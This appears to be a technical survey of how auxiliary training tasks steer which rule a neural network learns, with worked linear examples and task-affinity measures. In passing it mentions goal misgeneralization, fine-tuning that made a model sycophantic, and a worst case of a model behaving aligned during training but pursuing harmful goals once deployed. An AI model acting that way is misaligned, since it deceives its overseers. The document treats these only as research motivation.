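# Choosing auxiliary training tasks to steer how a model generalizes

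## Intended behaviour, proxies and auxiliary tasks

An auxiliary task is an extra task that developers train a machine-learning model on to influence something other than its performance on that task. For instance, developers may train a network that steers a car to also report where the lane markings are, even though nobody will use the report. Researchers began adding such tasks to neural networks around 1990, mostly to make them more accurate. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have since taken up the idea because extra training data might change how a model behaves in situations that its main training data leave open.

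### Two rules that fit the same photographs

Suppose a developer wants a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to tell wolves from dogs in photographs. She collects a few thousand pictures in which every wolf happens to stand on snow and every dog on grass or carpet. She uses them to train a neural network, which is essentially a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs the pictures through the network, computes a loss (a number that grows with the network's mistakes) and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. By the end, the network labels every training picture correctly.

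At least two rules would produce that result. The network could classify by the animal's shape or by the colour of the ground. Classifying by shape is the *intended behaviour*, the rule the developer wants the model to follow in every situation. Classifying by ground colour is a *proxy*, a different rule that gives the same answers on the main training data. Both rules fit that data without error, so the developer cannot tell from a low loss which one the network has learned. Testing on held-back photographs does not help, because the wolves in those stand on snow too.

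She needs a *disambiguating example*, such as a wolf on a lawn or a dog in a snowfield, on which the intended behaviour and the proxy give different answers. Pictures like these are *out-of-distribution*, meaning they come from a different kind of data than the training set. The held-back photographs are *in-distribution*.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) reports a small version of this experiment. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf and none of the huskies had snow behind it. On 60 other photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal's colour or pose. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Two of the ten were disambiguating examples, and the classifier got both wrong.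 Ten students still trusted it to work in the real world, and only 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. People can evidently miss a proxy even when they are shown disambiguating examples.

This can happen without anyone rigging the data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects examples of such proxies, which it calls shortcuts, from across the field. Image classifiers that recognized cows on grassland failed to recognize them at the beach. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but poorly on those from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scans, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

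They also built a toy case in which a network had to tell stars from moons. Three rules solved it: the object's shape, its position in the image, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A standard network learned position. A test that varied the objects' size would have exposed a network that counted pixels but not one that used position, so an out-of-distribution test catches only the proxies that its designer thought to break. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same processing to every part of an image, could not have learned the position rule. Architecture is therefore one source of *inductive bias*, the usual name for anything that makes a learner prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

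D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that even arbitrary details of training can affect how a model generalizes. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records, they trained models that differed only in details such as the random seed, which fixes the network's starting parameters. The models matched one another on familiar data but performed differently on stress tests, which are evaluations with inputs designed to probe for one particular behaviour.

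Such ties are the favourable case for steering generalization, because the model loses no accuracy by learning the intended rule. Often it does lose some. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried a doctor's judgement that might not be recoverable from the skin alone, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse on the training distribution. In another experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?*, a text classifier trained on newsgroup posts scored 94.0% on held-out posts from the same collection, while a second version, from which the researchers had removed many words that would not generalize, scored 88.6%. On a separate set of texts about religion, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned version 69.0%. In cases like these, extra data that push a model toward the intended rule work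 against the main training loss, and a developer who tests only on data like the training set will conclude that the extra data made the model worse.

### Measuring help and measuring steering

The *main task* is the one whose generalization the developer cares about, here telling wolves from dogs. She might add an auxiliary task that requires the network to also mark where the animal's ears are in each photograph. The *source* is the task trained on, and the *target* is the task on which researchers measure the effect. *Transfer* is the change in performance on the target caused by training on the source. It is positive if performance improves and negative if it worsens.

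Suppose that without the ear task, the network classifies 95% of held-out photographs correctly and answers by shape on 20% of a set of photographs of wolves on lawns and dogs in snowfields. Adding the ear task might raise accuracy on the held-out photographs to 97% but leave the share of answers by shape at 20%. The auxiliary task would then have been useful in the ordinary sense, without changing the network's reliance on the proxy. Alternatively, accuracy might stay at 95% while the share of answers by shape rises to 70%. A standard test would not detect this change, although the network would now follow a largely different rule. The *steering effect* is the change an auxiliary task causes in the model's answers on disambiguating examples, as in this second case. It can also be in the wrong direction, if the auxiliary task happens to reward attention to the background.

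### Three ways to use extra data

The developer could add examples of the main task that distinguish the intended behaviour from the proxy, such as photographs of wolves on lawns. A network that relies on snow would then make mistakes, and its loss would rise. To do this, she has to know what the proxy is and be able to obtain the examples and label them correctly. Removing one proxy may also leave others. If all the new wolves were photographed at a zoo, the network might rely on fences instead of snow. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that more data alone solves this problem, because very large datasets still contain systematic biases.

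Marking ears is a different kind of remedy. It needs no wolf on a lawn, only more information about the photographs she already has. Training one model on several tasks at once, with shared parameters, is *co-training*, and the set of tasks together with the share of the data each receives is the *mixture*. In the commonest arrangement, which Ruder (2017), in *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, calls hard parameter sharing, all tasks use the same early layers of the network and each has its own output layer on top. Training then lowers a weighted sum of losses, which for one auxiliary task is

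L = L_main + λ · L_aux

where λ sets how much the auxiliary task counts. At λ = 0 it has no influence. At larger values the shared layers have to compute features that serve both tasks, and finding ears requires looking at the animal. The hope is that the wolf-or-dog output will then draw on those features as well. Nothing compels it to. The network can find the ears perfectly and still decide by the snow, and much of what follows turns on when it does one and when the other.

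The developer could also train the network on something else first, perhaps drawings of animals on blank paper, and then on her photographs. Today's language models all learn in stages like this. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In *fine-tuning*, developers train the model further on a much smaller dataset chosen to produce a particular skill or manner. *Midtraining* comes between the two. Several groups now use it to train a model on synthetic documents about the values or character it should have, hoping to shape what it later learns from fine-tuning. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), the evidence that such effects survive later training is mixed. They may not last because later training can overwrite what the model learned in an earlier stage, whereas an auxiliary task mixed in with the main task keeps shaping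 the parameters until training ends.

### From accuracy to control

Rich Caruana, then at Carnegie Mellon University, did much to establish co-training as a method in the 1990s. In the best-known experiment in *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997), the main task was to predict the steering direction from a simulated road image reduced to a single line of 32 pixels. The eight auxiliary tasks included predicting the positions of the road's centreline and edges and the brightness of its surface. The network that learned all nine tasks had a steering error of 0.058, about 16% lower than the 0.069 of the best network trained on steering alone. Both kinds of network saw the same road images. To check that the content of the extra labels mattered, Caruana shuffled them at random among the training examples, and the advantage disappeared.

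One passage in that paper describes a problem similar to the wolf problem. Caruana observed that networks trained only to steer often ignored lane markings, which take up little of the image, change in appearance and are sometimes missing. A network that must also locate the markings has to develop features for them, which the steering output can then use. This claim is about which inputs the network relies on, so it concerns how auxiliary tasks steer generalization. However, the reported figure is the average error on test images from the simulator, with all eight auxiliary tasks present. Testing the claim would have required roads where the lane markings and other cues indicated different directions.

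Caruana's earlier paper, *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, is more explicit about the gap. It used artificial problems in which a network could reach either of two equally good solutions, and found that adding a second task that shared one of them usually led the network to that one. Caruana warned that the experiments showed only that networks tend toward the shared solution, and "not that the intersection is the right place to be".

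Later work mostly still aimed for accuracy, even when the reason for adding an auxiliary task was to influence what the network attends to. In *Auxiliary Tasks in Multi-task Learning*, Liebel and Körner (2018) trained networks on street scenes from a video game to estimate distances and to pick out cars and pedestrians. Distance estimates were known to rely on brightness gradients, which lighting distorts, so they added predicting the time of day as an auxiliary task to help the network separate light from geometry. They also added predicting the weather to help it tell objects from rain and reflections. Compared with training on the two main tasks alone, the weather task cut the distance error from 0.067 to 0.057 but lowered the score for picking out objects from 72.8% to 65.6%. The time-of-day task, which was meant to improve distance estimates, raised the distance error to 0.113. The test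 scenes came from separate parts of the game's map but had similar statistics to the training scenes, so the results don't show whether either task made the network less easily fooled by unusual light or rain. They do suggest that a plausible argument for what an auxiliary task will teach a network is only weak evidence of its actual effect.

Alignment researchers mainly worry about a model that already does well on its training data. They ask which of the many policies (rules for choosing what to do) with a similar loss it has learned, and whether developers can influence which one it learns. An assistant trained on conversations in which the honest answer was also the welcome one may have learned to be honest or to please. Experiments on goal misgeneralization have produced game-playing agents that competently pursue the wrong goal when it no longer coincides with the intended one. Side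 effects of narrow training raise the same problem. *Selective Generalization* fine-tuned a small language model to compute greatest common divisors, using a synthetic dataset that made the model sycophantic even though it contained no examples of sycophancy. It investigated whether the model could learn the mathematics without becoming sycophantic.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wants researchers to work on the general problem. Its research agenda *Learning Theory* starts from the observation that infinitely many functions fit any training set and diverge elsewhere, so inductive biases decide what a model does in new situations. The agenda aims to "understand and steer those biases", and it counts the curriculum, roughly the choice and order of training data, among their sources. In the worst case AISI describes, a model behaves like an aligned one throughout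 training and pursues harmful goals once deployed. Disambiguating examples for such a model, unlike those the wolf developer can get at a zoo, would be situations that developers may be unable to stage convincingly or to recognize. This makes indirect methods such as auxiliary tasks attractive.

The question is whether developers can deliberately choose auxiliary data that lead a model to learn the intended behaviour when the main data fit a proxy equally well. Success would mean that the model's answers on disambiguating examples move toward the intended ones, compared with the same training without the auxiliary data, and that performance on the main task does not collapse. The test examples should not resemble the auxiliary data too closely, or the model may have learned only to handle similar cases. The comparison also needs several training runs on each side, because D'Amour and colleagues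 found that models can differ considerably when only the random seed changes. Predicting the effect of auxiliary data is harder than measuring it. Caruana wrote in the 1990s that the only way to know whether an extra task helps is to try it, and he doubted that a theory would ever reliably predict which tasks help each other. Developers can follow that approach when they can test the intended behaviour, for example by photographing a wolf on a lawn, but otherwise they have to know beforehand what the auxiliary data will do.

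## How a second task changes the solution a network learns

Learning to find ears changes how a network tells wolves from dogs only if the two tasks come to use the same features inside the network. We can work out exactly when this happens for a network with only two inputs.

### A network with two inputs

Let each input be a pair of numbers (x1, x2), where x1 stands for the animal's shape and x2 for the colour of the ground. The intended behaviour is to output x1, and the proxy is to output x2. In all the main training data, x1, x2 and the label are equal. The pair (1, -1) is a disambiguating example, because the intended answer is 1 and the proxy's answer is -1.

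The network is linear, so each unit outputs a weighted sum of the numbers it receives. The inputs feed a layer of at least two hidden units, which feed the output. The whole network therefore computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 for some overall weights w1 and w2. Since x1 and x2 are equal in training, it makes no errors there as long as w1 + w2 = 1, so the overall weights can be (c, 1 - c) for any c. The intended behaviour has c = 1 and the proxy has c = 0. On the conflict input (1, -1), the network outputs 2c - 1.

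The data do not determine c, so its value depends on the training procedure. Suppose the developers add a penalty to the loss equal to a small multiple of the sum of the squared connection weights, usually called weight decay. As the multiple shrinks toward zero, the network with the lowest total loss approaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights among all networks that fit the data exactly.

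To see which exact fit a vanishing weight penalty selects, consider a single hidden unit with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, which together pass on a signal of strength ab. For a given strength σ, the penalty a² + b² is smallest when both weights are √σ, and it then equals 2σ. With several outputs, the overall weights form a matrix with one row per output. Any matrix can be split into separate channels, each mapping one direction in the inputs to one direction in the outputs. The strengths of these channels are the matrix's singular values. Giving each channel its own hidden unit minimizes the penalty, which is then twice the sum of the singular values. That sum is the *nuclear norm*, so a vanishing weight penalty selects the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. A two-by-two matrix can need two channels, so the network needs at least two hidden units.

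With the main task alone, the matrix has one row, so its only singular value is that row's length, √(c² + (1 - c)²). This is smallest at c = 0.5, so the main weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the output on the conflict input is 0, halfway between the intended answer and the proxy's.

Now add an auxiliary task with its own output. Its target is s·x1, where s is a positive number that sets how large the targets are, and in its data x1 and x2 vary independently. Only the weights (s, 0) fit those data. The matrix now has the rows (c, 1 - c) and (s, 0). For a matrix of this size, the squared nuclear norm is the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant. For c up to 1 this gives

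N² = c² + (1 - c)² + s² + 2s(1 - c)

The last term is what makes the tasks interact. If the two rows are drawn as arrows, the determinant is the area of the parallelogram between them, so the penalty charges the network for having its two outputs read different directions in the input. The charge disappears when both outputs read x1 alone. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = (1 + s)/2. Once c reaches 1, any further increase raises the cost, so

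c = min(1, (1 + s)/2)

and the conflict output, 2c - 1, is equal to s until it levels off at 1.

| Size of the auxiliary target (s) | Main weights | Output on (1, -1) | Main training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no auxiliary task) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Once the network fits both tasks exactly, it ends up with the same weights for any positive λ, the coefficient on the auxiliary loss. The size of the auxiliary targets does matter, because larger targets need a stronger x1 channel, which the network can then use for the main task with little further increase in its weights.

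### Changing the auxiliary task

If the auxiliary target is s·x2 instead, the main weights shift by the same amount toward the proxy. At s = 0.5 they become (0.25, 0.75), and at s = 1 the network follows the proxy completely. Co-training therefore strengthens whichever feature the auxiliary task uses, whether or not it is the intended one.

Flipping the sign of the auxiliary target, from s·x1 to -s·x1, has no effect on the main output. The absolute value of the determinant stays the same, and a hidden unit that depends on x1 can produce the new target through a negative weight. In this network, an auxiliary task affects which input the main output relies on, but not how it depends on that input.

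If x1 and x2 are equal in the auxiliary data too, the auxiliary task has no effect. The auxiliary weights only have to add up to s, and the solution with the smallest penalty has weights (0.5, 0.5) for the main output and (s/2, s/2) for the auxiliary output. For the auxiliary task to have an effect in this network, its data must include at least one example where x1 and x2 differ, but the main data doesn't need any. The auxiliary task also has no effect if the two tasks are trained in separate networks, because each network's penalty then depends only on its own weights and the main task's weights return to (0.5, 0.5).

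In all these variants, the main training loss is zero, and accuracy on held-out data of the same kind is perfect because x1 and x2 are equal there too. A developer who compared the variants only on such data would conclude that no auxiliary task had made any difference, although one produced the intended behaviour and another the proxy. Task-affinity scores computed from such data also miss the change, but tests on the worst group, the examples where a proxy fails, can detect it.

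### Three routes

Co-training can change the solution a network learns by ruling out some solutions, by lowering the penalty for using shared features, or by changing what the network learns first. The two-input network is an example of the second, because adding the auxiliary task leaves every value of c possible and changes only the penalty for each.

If the network in the same example had only one hidden unit, the auxiliary task would rule out some solutions. One unit can respond to only one direction in the input, and the auxiliary task forces that direction to be x1. The main weights must then be (1, 0) for any s above zero. A network with enough capacity for both features does not have this constraint.

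The order in which the network learns features doesn't affect the result in the example, because the penalty fixes the end point, but in practice it can matter a great deal. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps, and a feature learned early reduces the errors that would have led the network to learn another. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a case where the network first learns the proxy, a simpler feature that correlates with the label. The intended rule is XOR, which depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone. Data that would otherwise be enough to learn XOR are not enough when the proxy is present. An auxiliary task could help in such a case by making the intended feature useful from the start of training.

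### Networks with other wiring

Even in linear networks, the relation between s and c depends on how the network is wired. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, derived the corresponding penalty for a diagonal linear network, in which each input feature has its own path through the hidden layer. For each feature, the penalty is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared main and auxiliary weights. In the two-input example, the total is proportional to √(c² + s²) + (1 - c), which keeps falling until c reaches 1 for any s above zero. A diagonal network therefore reaches the intended behaviour with any nonzero auxiliary target, at least in the limit of a vanishing penalty, whereas a full linear network needs s = 1.

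Most practical networks are non-linear, and many use ReLU hidden units, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Weight decay encourages sharing in these networks too. According to *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023), if two hidden units have sufficiently similar incoming weights, replacing them with one shared unit lowers the penalized loss. But when Lippl and Lindsey gave ReLU networks a main task whose features were correlated with the auxiliary features (a cosine similarity of 0.9) but not identical, co-training beat training on the main task alone only when main examples were scarce. By their analysis, co-trained networks represent such features with entirely separate units. Pretraining on the auxiliary task and then fine-tuning did help, since fine-tuning can rotate an existing feature into a slightly different one. In the linear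 network, partial overlap between features always reduces the weight penalty somewhat, but a developer co-training a ReLU network cannot count on that if the features for finding ears only resemble those for recognizing a wolf's shape.

An auxiliary task can also change the solution a non-linear network learns when it is unrelated to the main task. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak, 2024) studies networks with one layer of ReLU units and a single number as input. The graph of such a network's output is made of straight pieces, with a bend for each hidden unit, and weight decay penalizes the bends. With one task, splitting a bend into two smaller bends in the same direction often leaves the total penalty unchanged, so infinitely many curves through the data can share the lowest penalty. With two or more tasks, each bend has a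 slope change for every task, and its penalty is the length of the vector that these changes form. By the triangle inequality, an additional bend between data points then raises the total penalty unless the slope changes at neighbouring points are parallel vectors. The probability that they are parallel is zero if the labels are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Adding a second set of labels for the same inputs, even unrelated ones, therefore almost always leaves a single solution, which joins neighbouring data points with straight lines.

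That solution may or may not be the intended one. The result complicates a control in Caruana's road experiment, where the gain in accuracy disappeared when he shuffled the auxiliary labels. Meaningless labels may still change what a network does between its training points. To attribute a steering effect to the content of an auxiliary task, researchers need to compare that task with both a meaningless task and no auxiliary task.

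### When related tasks fail to share

Linguists have run experiments similar to the two-input example, using real examples that distinguish between two rules. To turn "my yaks that do read don't giggle" into a question, an English speaker moves the main clause's helping verb to the front, giving "don't my yaks that do read giggle?" A learner that had seen only simpler sentences could just as well conclude that the first helping verb moves. The correct rule is hierarchical because it depends on how the sentence's parts nest, while the competing rule is linear because it depends only on word order. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), researchers tried to steer recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, toward the hierarchical rule. They trained 100 networks in each condition on two tasks, forming questions and changing past-tense sentences to the present. The data for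 one task fit both kinds of rule, while the data for the other clearly supported the hierarchical rule.

The effect was small. The score on disambiguating sentences rose from 0.01 to 0.09 for questions and from 0.04 to 0.17 for tense. The researchers then added helping verbs to the tense sentences, so that the two tasks used the same sentence structures. The score for tense rose to 0.99, while the score for questions fell back to 0.01. They did not count the tense result as a success, because the question data happened to include plain sentences in which a verb agreed with a distant subject, and these may have taught the networks directly how to handle the withheld tense examples. They suggest that networks trained on several tasks tend to form largely independent representations even when a shared one would do. Such a network has one set of parameters but behaves like the separate networks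 in the linear example.

Mulligan, Frank and Linzen (2021), in *Structure Here, Bias There*, added a third task (turning active sentences into passive ones) and trained some networks on auxiliary data that followed the linear rule. Co-training created a preference for the hierarchical rule in some combinations of tasks. The preference was stronger when the tasks shared operations such as moving a phrase or making a verb agree, but it was generally too weak to make the networks follow the rule consistently.

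Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, have shown stronger effects. *Extrapolation by Association* (Cai, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits. A network can do this with a procedure that works at any length or with one that fails on longer numbers, so testing it on longer numbers shows which kind it learned. Networks trained only on addition failed this test. Some networks could add numbers of up to about 32 digits when they were also trained on related tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits, such as subtraction, or a combination of adding without carrying and marking where carries occur. Training on copying the first of two long numbers did not help, so exposure to longer inputs was not enough. In most pairs of related tasks, the main task generalized better at the points in training when the two tasks relied on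 similar attention heads, the components that select which earlier parts of the input to use.

Accuracy remained low on sums longer than 32 digits, where the auxiliary data ended, so the networks had not learned a fully general procedure. The results also varied considerably between five random seeds, although the data were identical. In training runs that Cai and colleagues followed closely, accuracy on sums of up to 16 digits rose quickly and then held steady, while accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits kept fluctuating. A developer watching only the shorter sums would have had no reason to prefer one checkpoint to another, which is the same problem as in the linear example.

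### Diverse data without disambiguating examples

In the two-input network, extra data on which the proxy still works have no effect. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where such data do change the solution. The transformers in the paper read a sequence of tokens (units of text) in which a trigger token appears twice. After the second trigger, the model has to predict the token that followed the first. It can do this with an *induction head*, an attention head that finds the earlier trigger and copies the token after it. But in every training sequence, the filler before the first trigger was as long as the filler between the answer and the second trigger. If that length is ℓ, the answer is at position ℓ + 2 and the second trigger is at position 2ℓ + 3, so a model could also find the answer from its position alone. Both methods fit the training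 data perfectly, and they give different answers only when the two stretches of filler differ in length.

The researchers varied ℓ from sequence to sequence but always kept the two stretches equal, so they never added a disambiguating example. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer learns the induction head when the lengths are diverse enough and the positional shortcut when they are not. Their measure of diversity, the max-sum ratio, is

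R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ)

where q_ℓ is the share of sequences with length ℓ. If all sequences have ℓ = 3, R is 1. If the lengths 3 to 8 are equally common, it is about 0.27. The model generalizes when R falls below a threshold that is inversely proportional to the number of different trigger tokens.

This happens because, in the first steps of training, each length teaches the model a different positional link, such as one from position 9 back to position 5, but all lengths reinforce the same induction head. Greater variety in length therefore weakens each positional link. More kinds of trigger divide the signal for the induction head, so the threshold becomes stricter. The proof covers only one large training step for each of two weight matrices, in a model whose inputs already include the identity of the previous token. Kawata and colleagues saw the same trend in ordinary three-layer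 transformers, but with a less abrupt transition.

The linear example gives a similar result when extended to K kinds of main data, each with its own proxy that is zero in all the others. For instance, the wolves in one set of photographs might stand on snow and those in another behind fences. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights puts a weight of K/(K + 1) on the intended feature, because that feature works for all the data and each proxy works for only one kind. With one proxy the weight is 0.5, and with nine it is 0.9. For the wolf developer, photographs from many places could help even if each place had its own proxy, provided that the proxies differed.

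However, diversity does not always favour the intended rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) studied the competition between hierarchical and linear rules of grammar, and measured diversity by the number of different sentence structures in the training set. With few structures, models memorized their data. With an intermediate number, training was unstable. With many, models settled on the rule encouraged by the sentences that dominated the data.

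### The time it takes

The linear example describes where training ends but not how long it takes. In *grokking*, a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained small transformers on two or three arithmetic tasks at once, all using remainders after division by 97. The tasks shared every layer except the last. With the strongest weight decay, all three runs learned to generalize in the same order. Multiplication came first, after 12,300 to 17,900 steps, then sums of squares, and then addition, after 13,900 to 30,500. Xu suggests that sums of squares follow multiplication because the two share structure.

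The order was less regular with weaker weight decay. Several runs had ties, and in one the sums of squares came first. The third task also seems to have slowed learning of addition. At each of the five strengths of weight decay, networks trained on three tasks took on average about 60% to 90% more steps to generalize on addition than networks trained on two, although there were only three runs per setting. Training on related tasks together can thus delay when a network learns a rule.

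Weight decay had a much larger influence than the mixture. With two tasks, reducing weight decay to a tenth of its strongest value lengthened the time to generalization from about 13,000 steps to about 98,000. Without weight decay, the networks did not generalize within the training budget. The vanishing penalty in the linear example is an idealization that assumes unlimited training time. A developer who uses weak weight decay and stops when the training loss is close to zero may get a different solution from the one the penalty favours.

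### Tasks that suit different networks

A shared network also uses the same architecture for every task, but different tasks may need different inductive biases. Teney, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) by replacing the fixed non-linear functions inside a transformer with adjustable curves. They tuned the curves for one dataset, froze them, and trained new models with them on other datasets.

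On simple algorithmic tasks, the tuned architectures did much better than the standard transformer, and they learned four-digit addition two to three times faster. These gains rarely carried over to other tasks, except closely related ones such as addition with the digits in normal and in reversed order. Many tuned architectures did worse than the standard transformer on tasks they had not been tuned for. On English text and computer code, tuning helped only a little, and an architecture tuned for one dataset worked about as well on the others.

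This suggests that an auxiliary task using text or code is more likely than an algorithmic puzzle to suit the same kind of network as the main task. The evidence is indirect because Teney and colleagues swapped architectures between tasks and never trained one model on several tasks together. They also used models far smaller than current language models. As a next step, they propose tuning a single architecture for several tasks at once, which would show whether the poor transfer between algorithmic tasks is avoidable.

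## Measuring which tasks should be trained together

A developer with several tasks has to decide which of them should share a network, because sharing can help a task, harm it or make no difference. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2020), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, gave this problem, called *task grouping*, its usual form. The developer chooses a set of networks that fits a budget, such as the total computation they may use on each image. Each network is trained on one or more of the tasks, and every task must have at least one network. If several networks learn the same task, she uses the output of the one that does it best. The best grouping has the lowest total loss across all tasks.

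Under these rules, a network can train on a task whose output nobody uses. One grouping in the paper splits five vision tasks among three networks. Two of the networks learn to predict surface normals (the direction each visible surface faces) as an auxiliary task, only because this improves their other outputs. A small third network makes the surface-normal predictions that the developer uses.

A set of n tasks has 2ⁿ - 1 possible subsets, which is 31 for five tasks and more than a billion for thirty. Training a network on each soon becomes impossible, so researchers look for a cheap *task affinity*, a score for how much training on one task helps another. The usual yardstick for such scores is the gain from sharing:

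gain = (loss when trained alone - loss when trained together) / loss when trained alone

If a task's loss is 0.50 when it is trained alone and 0.45 when it is trained with another task, the gain is 10%. If the loss rises to 0.55 instead, the gain is -10%, which is negative transfer.

### Training the combinations

Standley and colleagues trained a network on each of the 31 possible combinations of five tasks, using Taskonomy, a collection of about four million images from 3D scans of some 600 buildings. The tasks were to label every pixel by type of object (semantic segmentation), estimate distances, predict surface normals, find keypoints, and find edges. They ran the experiment with a small network, with a larger one, and with the larger one on a twentieth of the data, then repeated it with a second set of five tasks. When they compared training two tasks together with training them separately,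 each single-task network had half the computation of the two-task network, so the total computation was the same.

The same pair of tasks could help or harm each other depending on the setting. When edge detection shared a network with semantic segmentation, it did 35% worse in the small network and 28% better in the larger one. With a twentieth of the data, it did 22% worse in the larger network. Across all pairs, the effects in the small network had almost no correlation with those in the larger one (r = 0.08).

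The researchers also could not predict the effects of co-training from earlier work on transfer learning, in which a network trains on one task and developers then reuse its features for another. Distance and surface normals had the highest transfer-learning affinity of any pair in the first set of tasks, but in the small network they did slightly worse together than apart. The correlation between transfer-learning affinity and co-training affinity ranged from -0.24 to -0.12 in the four settings. Each correlation was calculated from only ten pairs of tasks, so the data rule out a strong positive correlation but not a modest one. Still, a developer who knows that a task is useful for pretraining has little reason to assume that it will be useful in co-training.

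Surface normals helped other tasks most consistently, improving the other task in 15 of the 16 two-task networks that included them. Standley and colleagues suggest that this is because normals are uniform across a flat surface and change at its edges, so learning them teaches a network about shape, which other tasks can use. Yet the surface-normals task itself tended to do worse when it shared a network. A single score for each pair of tasks would hide this difference, so most later scores measure the effect of a source task on a target task.

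These networks had between 4 and 16.5 million parameters, far fewer than current models, and the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. Later work supports the finding that affinity depends on the network and the amount of data, as well as on the tasks.

Standley and colleagues also tried two ways to save computation. The first was to train every candidate network briefly and choose among them early. This cut training time by about 95%, but losses after the short runs correlated at only 0.49 with final losses, and the chosen groupings tended to be worse than the best ones. The second was to train a network on each pair of tasks and average the results to estimate losses for larger groups. If task A has a loss of 0.1 when trained with task B and 0.5 when trained with task C, its estimated loss in a network trained on all three is 0.3. Averaging produced groupings about as good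 as those from the full search, but with five tasks it saved only 45% of the training time.

The averages may work less well with more tasks. *Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction* (Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka, 2023) tested them on four datasets with 29 to 139 tasks each. Averaging explained about 40% of the variation in the gains of larger groups on the dataset where it did best, and almost none on a dataset with 139 tasks.

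### Looking one step ahead

Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, estimate all the affinities from one training run that includes every task. At a given point in the run, they save the shared parameters θ, take one gradient step on task i alone, and measure the loss of task j on the same batch of examples. They then restore the saved parameters and continue. The lookahead score is

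Z(i→j) = 1 - L_j(θ after the step on i) / L_j(θ)

The score from task i to task j is positive if the step on task i lowered task j's loss. Fifty and colleagues average these scores over the run, estimate a larger group's score by averaging over its pairs, and choose the groups with the highest total score.

Suppose two tasks share a single parameter θ, which starts at 0, and their losses are L_i = ½(θ - 3)² and L_j = ½(θ - 1)². With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on task i moves θ to 0.3. This lowers L_j from 0.5 to 0.245, so Z(i→j) = 1 - 0.245/0.5 = 0.51, and task i appears to help task j a great deal. A step on task j moves θ only to 0.1 and lowers L_i from 4.5 to 4.205, so Z(j→i) is about 0.07.

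But joint training ends at θ = 2, halfway between the two targets. A step on task i from that point raises L_j from 0.5 to 0.605, for an affinity score of -0.21. Task j's loss has also returned to its starting value, although training on task j alone would have brought it to zero. A developer who measured affinity only at the start would have chosen a harmful auxiliary task for task j.

Affinities in real networks also change during training. Fifty and colleagues found that every task seemed to help every other in the first steps. Groupings based on only the first quarter of the run were worse than groupings based on the whole run, though measuring every tenth step worked as well as measuring every step.

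Fifty and colleagues tested the method on nine yes-or-no attributes of faces in the CelebA dataset. It took about a twentieth of the time needed to train all pairs and found slightly better groups. However, grouping reduced the error only slightly. The nine error rates added up to 50.00 percentage points when one network learned everything, 49.49 with the four groups that the lookahead scores selected, and 48.57 with the best four groups, which the researchers found by training all 511 combinations. On the five Taskonomy tasks, the method's groups had a total loss 10.0% lower than a single network's. The best groups also depended on the training settings. The groups that were best at double the learning rate gave 1.2% to 3.2% lower accuracy at the original rate than the best groups for that rate.

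### When higher affinity leads to a higher loss

Fifty and colleagues also give an example in which the lookahead score favors the wrong partner for the next step. Task a has the loss ½(x₁² + 10x₂²), which has ten times as much curvature along x₂ as along x₁. The current point is (-2, -1), where the loss is 7. Tasks b and c have gradients of the same length as task a's but in different directions. The losses below are for a learning rate of 0.009.

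| Gradient step taken on | Task a's loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| b alone | 6.96 |
| c alone | 6.98 |
| a and b together | 6.09 |
| a and c together | 6.07 |

Task b has a higher affinity with task a than task c does because a step on b lowers task a's loss more, yet task a does better when it trains with c. A step on b helps along x₂ and does a little harm along x₁, while a step on c helps along x₁ and does a little harm along x₂. Task a's own step mostly reduces the error in x₂, which makes its loss less steep in that direction. As a result, b's step helps less and c's step does less harm. The lookahead score doesn't account for this because it measures each partner's step without task a's own.

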